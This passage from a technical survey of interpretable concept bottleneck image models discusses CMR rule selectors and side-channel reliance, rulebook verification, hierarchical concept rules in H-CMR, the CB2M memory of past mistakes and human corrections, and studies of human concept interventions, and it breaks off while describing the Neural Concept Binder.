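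Debot and colleagues present this robustness as a strength, which it is for accuracy, but it is also a warning sign for interpretability. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that some CBMs classify over 85% of the images in a 100-class dataset correctly even when their concepts are random strings of letters. In those models the encoder and the task predictor are both linear, so together they are equivalent to a single linear step from the image features to the answer, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues recommend comparing relevant with irrelevant concept sets as a standard test. If accuracy barely changes, the answers do not depend on what the concepts are. CMR works differently, but its stable accuracy on CelebA calls for the same suspicion.

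In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of selectors. Their models choose among a few formulas, which may be linear or built from operations the user has approved. They argue that the model stays "semantically transparent" because the chosen formula has only concepts as its inputs. But this doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the concepts. A linear formula also contains a constant, so if its concept weights are all zero, it gives the same result for every image. With one such formula for "yes" and another for "no", the selector would again determine every answer.

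### What the prototype term prevents

Debot and colleagues rely on the prototype term to keep CMR from learning empty rules. With 12 concepts, the rule "always" scores 0.5¹², or about 0.0002, against 1 for an exact match. The term therefore strongly discourages empty rules when there are many concepts, but with one concept, "always" still scores 0.5.

But the prototype term does not apply to examples whose answer is "no", so it does not limit which rules the selector uses for them. The need for correct answers can also outweigh the term. Debot and colleagues used it when training on CEBaB, yet the rulebook for negative reviews still contains one rule with no conditions, which always holds, and three that require the food to be both good and bad, which practically never hold. The selector can therefore produce either answer for almost any review. The rulebook for positive reviews contains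 a similar pair. The other rules on CEBaB are more sensible, but the rulebook alone does not show how often the selector uses each kind.

The CelebA model with 12 concepts has the same weakness. One of its rules for "male" holds for anyone who is neither bald nor blond. Another requires all 12 concepts at once, including "bald" and "blond hair". The selector's choice between these two rules can therefore determine whether the model answers "male" for anyone who is neither bald nor blond.

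Even with perfect prototypes, the selector would still have to choose between answers wherever examples with different answers share the same concepts. For example, the rule that CMR learned for both 3 and 4 matches the concepts of 3 + 1 in every respect. It therefore receives the highest possible prototype score, and the selector still has to choose between the two sums.

### Measuring reliance on the selector

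Debot and Marra treat CMR's selector as a side channel and propose a way to measure how much a model relies on it. They call a model functionally interpretable if people can follow the calculation that leads to its answer, and representation-interpretable if that calculation uses only inputs people can understand.

A linear layer that puts all its weight on one unlabelled neuron is functionally interpretable even though people cannot understand its input, whereas a neural predictor that uses only concepts has understandable inputs but is not functionally interpretable. CMR's rules make it functionally interpretable, but the selector's choice is not an input that people can understand, even if the selector receives only concept predictions.

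The measurement compares two ways of running the same model. In default mode, the side channel works as usual. In bottleneck mode, the model replaces the side channel's output with a value that does not depend on the image. For CMR, this means applying all the rules at once and answering "yes" if any of them holds. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same answer:

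SIS = inputs with the same answer in both modes / all inputs

For the CelebA model with one concept, the rule "always" makes every answer in bottleneck mode "yes", so every "no" in default mode lowers the score.

A score measured on a test set is an estimate, and Debot and Marra use a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, to limit its likely error. With n test inputs, the probability of an error of at least ε is no more than 2·exp(−2nε²). For 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points, so a measured score of 60% puts the true score between about 56% and 64%. The paper gives a range of 58% to 62% for this example, but a margin that small would require about 4,600 inputs.

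Debot and Marra tested CMR and four other models with side channels on CelebA and digit addition. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. On digit addition, even those with neural predictors did so, although the concepts determine the sum and the predictors could have learned to compute it from them.

Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for disagreement between the two modes. The models with neural predictors learned to add accurately without their side channels. Models whose predictors can only combine concepts linearly had to depend on the side channel to be accurate. CMR did no better until it received the decision tree's rules.

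Debot and Marra trained a linear model with a side channel on CelebA, with and without the independence penalty. The penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%. Without it, many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unlabelled neurons, whereas with it, the large weights belonged to concepts such as "gray hair".

The penalty also made models respond better to concept interventions, because they relied more on the concepts. But a good response does not prove that a model is independent of its side channel. Debot and Marra point out that a model can use its concepts heavily and still receive a lot of information about the answer through the side channel. So CMR's perfect score on MNIST+ after interventions does not show how much it relied on the selector.

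*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes that additional information is a problem. It examines a model with 22 concept values and 500 unlabelled ones. For each class, it compares the five values that matter most to this model with the five that matter most to a model considered interpretable, and on average 4.31 of them are the same. The paper also argues that people can still correct concepts in such models, and that there is no good reason to prefer a less accurate model without the extra information. However, hundreds of small contributions can together outweigh five large ones, which a list of the top five would not reveal. The SIS suits this question better because it tests whether the answers change.

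For the SIS, Debot and Marra assume that the labelled concepts are interpretable and that other measures have prevented leakage. A model that used only its concepts would therefore score 100% even if its "has stripes" concept responded to grass.

### Verifying a rulebook before use

Although the selector's choices are unpredictable, some guarantees hold whichever rule it chooses. Debot and colleagues show how to prove them by writing the whole rulebook as one logical formula. Their example has two concepts and two rules. Let c1 stand for "red", c2 for "square" and y for "apple", and let s1 and s2 mean that the selector has chosen rule 1 or rule 2. Rule 1 is "apple if red" and rule 2 is "apple if red and not square". The formula has two parts:

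- Exactly one of s1 and s2 is true.
- y is true if and only if (s1 and c1) or (s2 and c1 and not c2).

A property is proved if it is true in every case that the formula allows. There are eight such cases:

| Red | Square | Answer with rule 1 | Answer with rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | apple | apple |
| yes | yes | apple | not apple |
| no | no | not apple | not apple |
| no | yes | not apple | not apple |

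"Apple" appears in the table only in rows where "red" is true, so the formula guarantees that y implies c1. It also guarantees that anything red and not square is an apple. It does not guarantee that y implies not-c2, because a red square counts as an apple under rule 1. The selector affects the result only in the second row.

CMR adds up the weighted results of its rules instead of applying just one, but the guarantees still hold with hard concepts. The total can exceed 0.5 only if at least one rule holds, and fall below 0.5 only if at least one fails. With soft concepts, some guarantees may not hold. For example, if "red" and "not square" each have a probability of 0.7 and the selector puts all its weight on rule 2, the total is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the answer is "not apple".

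Debot and colleagues checked properties with a simple program that tries every combination of concept values. Twelve concepts have 4,096 combinations, but 37 have about 137 billion, and for such cases they recommend specialised verification tools. Some properties can be checked without a program, by reading the rules. CMR can guarantee "never apple when blue" exactly when every rule for "apple" requires "blue" to be false. If even one rule does not, some combination of concepts that includes "blue" satisfies it, and the selector might choose that rule.

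On MNIST+, Debot and colleagues verified that the model never answers "yes" to any sum when the encoder predicts two different digits for the same image. This shows that the rules are coherent, but not that they add correctly. With the correct rulebook, we could also prove something stronger, such as that if the answer is 8 and the first digit is 3, the second must be 5. But we could not prove the reverse, that 3 and 5 always lead to the answer 8, because the selector could choose the rule for 4 + 4.

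On CelebA, the property was that "bald" excludes "wavy hair", and the check used the model with 12 concepts. Two of its three rules for wavy hair require "bald" to be false. The third requires all 12 concepts to be true, and Debot and colleagues disregard it because nobody can be both bald and blond. But the rulebook does not contain that fact, and the encoder predicts each concept separately, so nothing in the formula prevents it from predicting both. The proof therefore also assumes that the encoder never predicts all 12 concepts for the same face, which is very plausible but which the program cannot verify.

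Under the same assumption, the model can never classify a person as male if the encoder predicts "bald", because the other two rules for "male" also require "bald" to be false. Anyone who read these rules could see the mistake before using the model, but it would be much harder to spot in a neural predictor.

All these proofs are about predicted concepts, which may not match the image. Suppose every rule for "apple" requires "red" to be true and "blue" to be false. If the encoder predicts "red" and not "blue" for a blue ball under a red lamp, the model can answer "apple" without violating the proof that it never does so when "blue" is predicted. Such mistakes are not rare on difficult images. CMR's encoder got about 13% of the concept values wrong on CelebA.

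A more accurate encoder would make these errors less common on similar images, but the proof would still depend on what the concepts stand for. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2025) illustrate this with the rule "not C1 or C2", which can be safe or dangerous depending on what C1 and C2 mean. Similarly, a proof might show that a model never answers "zebra" unless "has stripes" is true. That proof stays valid even if the encoder detects grass instead of stripes.

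## Rules that define concepts by other concepts

CMR's rules combine concepts into an answer, but an opaque encoder still predicts every concept from the image. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* introduces the Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner (H-CMR), whose memory holds rules for the concepts as well as for the answer. A driving model might store the rules "danger in front if pedestrian present" and "brake if danger in front". People can read in these rules how one concept depends on another.

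### From parent concepts to a prediction

A concept's parents are the concepts that appear in its rules. A concept whose rules are all empty has no parents and is a source concept. The encoder predicts source concepts directly from the image, as in an ordinary CBM. The model then computes the other concepts, parents first, much as CMR computes an answer. A rule selector weights each concept's stored rules, and the model adds up the weighted results. Here the selector receives the parents' values and the encoder's embedding of the image. The model rounds each total to true or false before using it to compute other concepts.

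For concept i, with e for the embedding and r_ik for its k-th rule, the total is

p(c_i = 1) = Σ_k p(k | e, parents) · l(parents, r_ik)

The rounding keeps the calculation manageable. An exact result would require summing over every combination of parent values, and the number of combinations doubles with each added parent.

The embedding contains two vectors per concept, one for "true" and one for "false", much like those in a Concept Embedding Model. When the selector weighs the rules for "danger in front", it receives only the vectors for the current values of that concept's parents. No label restricts what these vectors contain, so they could give the selector information about a fallen tree even if no concept covers fallen trees.

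Rules use the same three roles as in CMR: positive (P), negative (N) and irrelevant (I). A rule's value is

l(c, r) = Π_j (1[r_j = P]·1[c_j = 1] + 1[r_j = N]·1[c_j = 0] + 1[r_j = I])

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The formula printed in the H-CMR paper lacks the last term. Without it, an irrelevant concept would contribute a factor of 0, and any rule that ignored even one concept would always fail. The term has to be there, as it is in the CMR formula of Debot and colleagues, and H-CMR's own proofs depend on rules that ignore most concepts.

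### How the model avoids circular definitions

If "danger in front" depended on "brake" and "brake" depended on "danger in front", the model would have nowhere to start. H-CMR therefore learns a number for each concept, called its priority. A concept may appear in another concept's rules only if its priority is higher, and the model sets every other role to "irrelevant". (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the formulas use this one, and either would prevent circles.)

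Suppose the model has learned these priorities:

| Concept | Priority | Concepts its rules may use |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian present | 3 | none |
| danger in front | 2 | pedestrian present |
| brake | 1 | pedestrian present, danger in front |

A concept's rules can use only concepts with a higher priority number, which prevents circular definitions. "Brake" has priority 1 and "pedestrian present" has priority 3, so "brake" cannot appear in the rules for "pedestrian present". For the same reason, a concept cannot appear in its own rules.

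The priorities allow links between concepts but don't require them, so "brake" might not depend on "pedestrian present". The researchers prove that H-CMR can represent every graph without cycles and can never produce one with a cycle. Training determines the order of the concepts, which may not match the order in which a person would explain them. The concept with the highest priority can't have parents, so the model must always predict at least one concept directly from the image.

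### How one correction changes other concepts

In an ordinary CBM, correcting "pedestrian present" can change the answer but leaves the other concepts as they were. In H-CMR the correction can spread. Suppose the encoder misses a pedestrian at dusk and outputs 0.3, which the model rounds to false. "Danger in front" has two rules:

- Rule 1: danger in front if pedestrian present.
- Rule 2: danger in front if no pedestrian present. The selector can use this one for other dangers, such as a fallen tree.

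The selector gives rule 1 a weight of 0.9 and rule 2 a weight of 0.1. Rule 1 fails and rule 2 holds, so the total is 0.1 and "danger in front" is false. The only rule for "brake" is "brake if danger in front", so the car does not brake.

Now a person sets "pedestrian present" to true. Rule 1 holds and rule 2 fails. With the same weights, the total rises to 0.9, "danger in front" becomes true, and the car brakes.

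The weights can change too, because the selector receives the corrected value and the vector for "pedestrian present is true" instead of the one for false. If the weights moved to 0.95 and 0.05, the total would be 0.95. But if they moved to 0.3 and 0.7, the total would be 0.3, "danger in front" would stay false and the correction would have no further effect. Training discourages the second shift if scenes with pedestrians in the data are usually dangerous, but with a pair of opposite rules the selector can still make "danger in front" true or false, as CMR's selector can with the answer.

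Corrections spread only from parents to the concepts that depend on them. Setting "danger in front" to true makes the car brake but does not change "pedestrian present".

Other models spread corrections without readable rules. Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models learn how concepts vary together, so a correction can affect any related concept. Causal Concept Graph Models learn a graph like H-CMR's, but neural networks compute each concept from its parents. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also uses a learned graph, which people can plot to see the links between concepts. It applies the graph with or without concept labels. The model in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) starts from a causal graph and calculates exactly how a correction changes the probabilities of the remaining concepts.

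### Accuracy and corrections in the experiments

The researchers tested H-CMR on four datasets, with three runs each. On MNIST addition, they also treated the sums as concepts, for a total of 39. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. It has no concept labels, so a language model proposed the concepts and an image-text matching model assigned the labels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore measures agreement with that model's labels.

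The synthetic set consists of pairs of handwritten zeros and ones with seven concepts. The first two are each true 70% of the time when the corresponding image shows a 1, and never when it shows a 0. Each of the other five is true if exactly one of two earlier concepts is true, and otherwise has a 5% chance of being true. Even a model that read every digit correctly would make mistakes on the first two concepts, and correcting those two gives a lot of information about the rest.

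H-CMR predicted concepts about as accurately as Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models, Causal Concept Graph Models and a plain neural network. The scores were roughly 80% to 90% on CUB, 50% to 65% on the synthetic set and about 98% on MNIST addition. The MNIST addition score is less impressive than it looks because only three of the 39 concepts are true for any pair of images, so a model that marked every concept false would get 92% of them right.

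The researchers then corrected more and more concepts, starting with the sources of H-CMR's graph. (One passage in the appendix gives the reverse order, but the stated reason, that early concepts have more influence, fits only the order given here.) H-CMR's accuracy rose far more than the plain network's. Both models started at a similar level and received the same corrections, so the extra gain came from concepts that nobody had corrected. H-CMR did as well as or better than the two other models that link their concepts.

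This order of correction suits H-CMR because parents come before the concepts that depend on them. When the researchers corrected concepts in random order, H-CMR still did better than the plain network and the Causal Concept Graph Model on CUB, but the Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model, which does not depend on any order among concepts, overtook it. When they corrected the most uncertain predictions first, H-CMR did best on every dataset except the synthetic one.

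### Training with supplied rules

As with CMR, people can write rules for H-CMR during training. They can also fix the order of the concepts or forbid one concept from being a parent of another. The researchers used MNIST addition to test whether supplied rules reduce the need for labels. They gave the model rules that defined 18 concepts by 10 others, forced those 10 to be source concepts, and trained it with about 1% to 10% of the concept labels.

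H-CMR stayed accurate even with few labels when it had the supplied rules, and it did worse without them. The plotted accuracies lie between roughly 94% and 98%, so the rules improved accuracy by a few percentage points at most.

If the source concepts are right, the concepts that supplied rules define from them are right as well. Supplied rules also help when a training example has a label only for a defined concept, because the error signal can pass back through the rule to the source concepts. With the rule "danger in front if pedestrian present", a photograph labelled only "danger in front" can help train the pedestrian detector.

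But a source concept trained this way learns from the labels of the concepts it helps define, instead of from its own labels. If most of the dangers in the photographs were fallen trees, training would push "pedestrian present" towards detecting trees. The rule would still be true of real pedestrians, and the photographs would still get the right label for danger. Direct labels for "pedestrian present" would counteract this push, which is a reason to keep some even when the rules are known.

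### Are the learned rules definitions?

Some of H-CMR's learned rules come close to definitions. For the sum 7, one rule requires a 5 in the first image and a 2 in the second. Another rule predicts that the first digit is 0 if it is none of the other nine digits. This rule is correct as long as every image shows exactly one digit, but it makes "0" the category for anything that isn't another digit. The model would classify a letter as a 0 if the encoder detected none of the other digits and the selector used this rule.

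Other rules describe regularities in the data. On CUB, the model learned "black throat if not yellow throat". The two colours exclude each other, but a bird with a white throat also satisfies the condition. On CIFAR-10, it learned "hooves if long neck", which works for horses but fails for swans. The researchers accept such rules because only the rule that the selector chooses has to give the right result, whereas a definition would have to hold without the selector. To apply "hooves if long neck" correctly, the selector needs information from the embedding to determine which long-necked animals have hooves.

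The embedding also keeps the final answer accurate when concepts are missing. On MNIST addition, H-CMR still added accurately with as few as 2 of the 20 digit concepts, while an ordinary CBM and the Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model did not. As with CMR, the missing information must have reached the answer through the choice of rules.

Even a perfect set of definitions would connect the concepts only to one another. If the source concept "has stripes" responds to grass instead of stripes, the rules carry that mistake into every concept that depends on it. The rules can help someone trace a wrong answer back to "has stripes", but they cannot show why the encoder predicted stripes.

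### The model's reasoning and causes in the world

The researchers stress that H-CMR is not meant to learn causes. Its graph shows which concepts the model uses to predict others. A rule such as "fire if smoke" can predict well even though fire causes smoke. The rule also suits corrections, because a person who points out overlooked smoke is adding evidence about the scene. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know what happens when a stage crew switches on a smoke machine, since making smoke does not start a fire.

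In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough". A reader might conclude from it that suppressing the cough lowers the risk of cancer. They criticise earlier concept graphs for capturing only associations, and build theirs by combining patterns in the data with a language model's judgements about which links are causal, based on retrieved documents. This improves the graph but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. On data simulated from a network of 17 links between proteins, the language model's judgements reduced the number of wrong links from 17 to 7.

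One experiment by De Felice and colleagues separates errors in the graph from errors in the encoder. Every odd digit was green in the training data, while every even digit was green in the test data. The training pattern implied a link from colour to parity, which the language model correctly removed. All the models, including theirs, still failed at first because the encoders had learned the false pattern. When the researchers replaced the predicted digits with the true ones, their model reached about 90% accuracy and improved more than any other. The better graph made this replacement more useful, but it did not correct the encoder's errors in reading the digits.

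### Relations that people specify

Designers can also fix the relations between concepts in advance. The model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a predefined graph of relations and lets a user choose whether a correction affects only the answer or other concepts too. In ordinary CBMs, switching off "animal" leaves "dog" on. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses this contradiction with a model that infers from encodings of the concept names that "dog" falls under "animal", so switching off "animal" also switches off "dog".

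Some medical concepts have exact definitions. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that compares two brain scans to assess how a tumour has responded to treatment. A neural network predicts four measurements: the tumour's volume and a diameter-based measure of its size on each scan. Fixed clinical formulas then compute six further concepts. One of these indicates progression if the volume has grown by at least 40% from a measurable starting size.

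If the network predicts 10 cm³ on the first scan and 13 cm³ on the second, the growth is 30% and this concept is false. If a doctor corrects the second volume to 15 cm³, the growth becomes 50% and the concept becomes true. Unlike in H-CMR, no selector can weaken a correction's effect on these concepts, because each has only one formula.

The final classification is less transparent, because a neural network makes it from both the concepts and the encoder's internal vectors for the four measurements. Tarek and colleagues acknowledge that these vectors may carry additional information. With only 361 pairs of scans from a dataset of 91 patients, the model scored 0.48 out of 1 on a measure that gives its four classes equal weight.

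The formulas define "growth of at least 40%" in terms of the two volumes, but the volumes still depend on the encoder and its labels, which came from software that outlines tumours automatically. If the software regularly missed part of a tumour, an encoder that matched every label would miss it too, and the model would apply the correct formula to volumes that were too small.

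## A memory of past mistakes and human corrections

A rule memory does not help when the encoder predicts the wrong concepts from an image. The Concept Bottleneck Memory Model (CB2M) of Steinmann and colleagues is meant to handle those errors. It adds a memory of past mistakes and human corrections to an ordinary CBM and leaves the encoder and task predictor unchanged. The model can reuse old corrections on new images and flag images for a person to check.

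### How the model uses its memory

CB2M has two memories. The mistake memory holds encodings of images that the model got wrong. An encoding is the list of numbers that enters the last layer of the concept encoder, which predicts the concepts. The intervention memory holds people's corrections, such as "red: true", each linked to the encoding of the image that prompted it.

When a new image arrives, the model measures the Euclidean distance between its encoding and the stored ones. What happens next depends on the purpose:

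- To detect a likely mistake, the model counts the stored mistakes within a distance t of the new image. If there are at least k, it flags the image.
- To reuse a correction, the model looks only at the nearest stored mistake. If that lies within t, the model overwrites the new image's concept values with the stored correction and recomputes the answer. Otherwise it predicts as usual.

For detection, an image enters the memory only if the final answer was wrong and too few of its concepts were right. This excludes images where the encoder did well but the task predictor made the error, because correcting their concepts would not help.

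Suppose that encodings consist of only two numbers, and that the memory holds two photographs of apples under blue light, at (1, 1) and (1, 4). Both have the correction "red: true". With t = 2.5 and k = 2, the model treats two new photographs as follows:

| New photograph | Encoding | Distances to stored mistakes | Flagged | Correction reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple under blue light | (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | yes | "red: true" |
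| Blue ball in daylight | (5, 1) | 4 and 5 | no | none |

If t were 4.5, the blue ball would also receive "red: true", and the model would call it an apple.

### Choosing the distance

For reuse, Steinmann and colleagues want the largest t at which corrections stay valid, meaning they never turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the strict version of this condition, a correction that is valid for one image must be valid for every image within t of it. A looser version requires only that reuse not lower accuracy on the whole dataset. In the example, the strict version rules out t = 4.5 because of the ball, but the looser one allows it because the model gets one of the two new photographs right with or without reuse.

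To choose t, they filled the memory with mistakes from the validation images, simulated the corrections, and compared values of t on the training images. This search is quick because the network needs no retraining. They chose 3.5 for bird photographs and 7 to 8.5 for coloured digits.

Neither condition checks the concepts, so the choice of t protects only the model's answers. If an answer was already wrong, any correction counts as valid, even one that makes more of the concept values wrong.

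### What reuse repaired

No people took part in the experiments. Steinmann and colleagues took the corrections from the datasets' labels and used independently trained CBMs, so that true concept values would be likely to improve the answers. They compared CB2M with the unchanged CBM and with fine-tuning, which means training the CBM further on the data that the corrections came from. The class accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

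| Test | CBM | CB2M | Fine-tuned CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted CUB photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| MNIST, few 9s in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| MNIST, misleading colours | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |
| Street numbers | 51.0 | 57.3 | not reported |

All three tests on digit images use the even-or-odd task, so correcting a concept means stating which digit the image shows. When a correction is reused, the new image is given the correct digit for its nearest stored mistake.

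The CUB test favoured the model because every stored mistake had a near-duplicate in the test. The corrections came from the original test photographs, and the model reused them on copies of the same photographs with blur, noise, blacked-out areas or changed colours.

On the images where CB2M applied a correction, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7% on CUB and from 20.1% to 85.9% on the coloured digits. But it reused corrections for only about 289 of the nearly 6,000 CUB photographs, and it applied no correction to 87% of the CBM's mistakes on CUB and 73% on the coloured digits. In return, it interfered with only about 1% of the answers that were already right on CUB and 3% on the coloured digits.

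The paper reports that concept accuracy on the whole CUB test set rose from 94.7% to 98.7%, which looks like a misprint. The corrections applied to about 5% of the photographs and raised concept accuracy on those from 86.4% to 99.0%, which can add only about 0.6 points overall.

The street-number test used a model trained on handwritten digits, which scored 51.0%, no better than guessing. The corrections came from a fifth of the street-number training images. The model got about half of those wrong, so the memory needed corrections for roughly a tenth of the training set, which is a lot of human work for a gain of six points.

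On ordinary MNIST, where the CBM was already 97.7% accurate, the memory changed nothing. CB2M is useful for errors that recur, and the remaining mistakes were too different from one another for a correction to one to apply to another.

### Fine-tuning or a memory

Fine-tuning beat CB2M by 13 points on the coloured digits. It changes the encoder, so it can affect images that are far from any stored mistake. But it needed several passes through the data. After a single pass it reached 67.4% on CUB and 70.6% on the coloured digits, both below CB2M. When the training data contained few 9s, CB2M did better no matter how long the fine-tuning lasted.

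The memory gives people control over corrections. A person can add an entry and it takes effect at once. If a correction is wrong, someone can find it and delete it, whereas fine-tuning spreads a correction's influence across the network's weights, where nobody can pick it out.

The entries are only partly readable. "Red: true" is clear, but the encoding next to it is a list of numbers, so a person would also need the original photograph to judge whether a correction belongs in the memory.

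### Finding mistakes before anyone corrects them

The usual way to find likely mistakes is softmax confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer. Steinmann and colleagues compared this with counting nearby stored mistakes. They scored both methods by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here measures how often a method ranks a mistake above a correct answer.

On the coloured digits, the memory scored 83.4 and softmax confidence 65.7. On a version of CUB in which a coloured patch revealed the species during training but was missing from the test, the scores were 85.1 and 77.4. A model that has learned a misleading cue can be confidently wrong, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. The memory contained some images without the cue, so it had examples of the resulting mistakes.

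When the data had no misleading cues, the memory had little or no advantage. It scored 84.8 against 83.7 on ordinary CUB, but only 64.6 against 93.3 on ordinary MNIST. Combining the two methods worked at least as well as the better one in all four tests for which the paper reports the combination.

Once the model has flagged an image, a person still has to decide which concepts to check. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that halving the error on CUB took 43 corrections in random order but 12 when they started with the most uncertain concepts. Another of their methods ranks concepts by how much a correction is expected to change the answer. When Steinmann and colleagues used this method on the images that CB2M had flagged, correcting 10 of the 28 groups of bird concepts achieved about 60% of the possible improvement.

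### What the corrections reveal about meaning

Unlike a rulebook, the memory records individual cases in which the encoder and a person disagreed, and many of these together can reveal a pattern. If most corrections to "has stripes" change it from true to false for horses in meadows, a reader may well suspect that the encoder responds to grass.

But the memory contains only disagreements that somebody noticed. When the model gives a concept the right value for the wrong reason, as with a zebra in tall grass, there is no wrong value for anyone to correct.

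A correction also doesn't change what the concept means inside the model. The encoder is unchanged, so it will still detect stripes in every meadow, and any horse farther than t from a stored mistake will still get the wrong value. When the model reuses a correction, the value comes from a label that someone gave to a different photograph, so the explanation "not a zebra, because it has no stripes" doesn't describe anything the encoder found in the image.

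Reuse also assumes that images with similar encodings share the same error, which can fail when the encoder has learned a concept wrongly. An encoder that relies on grass may place a zebra in a meadow close to a horse in a meadow. The correction "has stripes: false", which was right for the horse, could then cause a wrong prediction for the zebra. A larger memory increases this risk. Steinmann and colleagues found that accuracy on the corrected images fell somewhat as they added entries, though it stayed far above the CBM's.

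### When people correct wrongly

CB2M relies on people's corrections being right. Steinmann and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a malicious user could insert false corrections, though they add that people can inspect the memory for them. An honest mistake can do the same damage. In an ordinary CBM, a wrong correction affects one prediction, while in CB2M it affects every later image within t until someone deletes it. Because the model uses only the nearest entry, other entries cannot override a bad one. Steinmann and colleagues suggest combining several corrections as a future improvement.

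Studies with people give reason for concern about human corrections. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) let 173 people edit a model's concepts. Those who classified sparrows changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. Those who classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using vaguer concepts such as "time pressure", changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones. About a third of the participants never changed anything.

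So people were better than chance at finding errors, but right values usually far outnumber wrong ones. At these rates, editing repairs more values than it spoils only if more than 13% of the bird values, or 29% of the email values, were wrong to begin with. The encoder that Koh and colleagues trained on CUB got about 3% of the concepts wrong. With an encoder that accurate, people who edited as they did on the bird values would spoil about five values for each one they repaired.

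Some of these edits were probably not meant as corrections. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) observed 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology as they diagnosed skin conditions with a CBM. They classified 48 of the doctors' 93 edits as error corrections and the other 45 as adjustments, made when a doctor was unsure or wanted to see how the prediction would change. Among lay people playing blackjack, 160 of 243 edits were adjustments. A memory that stored every edit would store many adjustments, so users would have to confirm which edits to keep.

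An expert's errors also do more harm on some concepts than on others. *Measuring What Matters* tested this with a CBM that classifies drawings of robots and gets 84.5% right on its own when it has all the relevant concepts. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised accuracy to 88.6% by checking at most one uncertain concept per robot, but only to 86.0% by checking all of them. Each further check could replace a right value with a wrong one.

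A language model that was also right about 80% of the time lowered accuracy to 83.6% when it checked every uncertain concept. Its errors were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Swapping its answers on that concept with the expert's also swapped the gains. This is a problem for a memory of corrections, because people who repeatedly misjudge the same concept in the same kind of image would supply the kind of entry that the concept-based model reuses.

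One response is to have the model learn when asking a person is worthwhile. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025), the model decides for each concept, and for the final answer, whether to predict or defer to a person. A wrong prediction carries a penalty of 1. Deferring carries a penalty of λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong. The best policy is to defer only when λ plus the person's chance of error is less than the model's chance of error. If the model would be wrong 30% of the time and the person 20%, the model should defer at λ = 0.05 but not at λ = 0.15.

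CB2M's flags depend only on where the model went wrong before, not on this comparison. On CUB, Pugnana and colleagues simulated people whose concept labels reflected the uncertainty of the original annotators. Deferring concepts to these simulated people was no better than deferring only the final answer.

Wrong labels during training are harder to undo. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting every concept brought a model trained on clean labels to 99.8% accuracy. A model trained at a noise level of 40% was less accurate with every concept corrected than the clean model was with no corrections, and even slight errors in the corrections lowered its accuracy markedly further.

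### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Human help matters most when the images differ from those in training, as with a noisy x-ray that a doctor can still read. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of correcting concepts on such images. With all concepts corrected, a plain CBM was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, because each correction replaces the encoder's output with a fixed number.

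In Concept Embedding Models and models with side channels, accuracy on noisy images stayed much lower even after every concept was corrected. Correcting the concepts does not remove the extra numbers these models compute from the distorted image, a problem Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning. Their model gives each concept a fixed vector and adds an image-specific one, multiplied by 1 − H, where H measures the uncertainty of the concept prediction from 0 to 1. Noise tends to make the predictions less certain, which shrinks the image-specific part. The model responded to corrections on noisy images much better than Concept Embedding Models did.

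De Santis and colleagues found that corrections also helped their mixtures of formulas recover accuracy on very noisy images, provided that the formulas had the same form as the true relation between the concepts and the answer.

Another difficulty is that CB2M must recognise a situation before it can reuse a correction. In the CUB test, two kinds of speckled noise disrupted the encodings so much that the model reused far fewer corrections than under the other distortions. The memory may therefore go unused on the images where corrections would help most.

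Even a correct value can increase a model's error if the other concepts stay as they are. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) corrected 50 bird concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, in models with a side channel (*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*). They had trained these models to do well once all the concepts were correct, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. A training penalty on harmful steps reduced this share to 51.4% and hardly changed accuracy.

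The increases in error were small on average. Verghese and colleagues suggest they occur because a partial correction can give the task predictor a combination of values unlike any it was trained on. A stored correction that covers only some concepts carries the same risk each time the model reuses it, because the encoder may predict different values for the remaining concepts on each image.

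## Concepts learned without labels and stored as examples

Rule memories and correction memories both need people to choose the concepts and label them in many images. *Neural Concept Binder* describes a model (NCB) that learns concepts from unlabelled images and stores examples of each one. These concepts have no names, so a person has to work out what each one stands for from its examples.

### From an unlabelled image to a symbol

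NCB builds and uses its memory in five steps:

1. It separates the objects. A network called SysBinder divides the image among several slots, which are lists of numbers that compete for parts of the image. Ideally, each object gets its own slot.
2. It separates each object's properties. Every slot consists of blocks, and ideally one block encodes the colour and another the shape.
3. It clusters the encodings. Within each block, an algorithm groups encodings that lie close together and determines how many groups there are.
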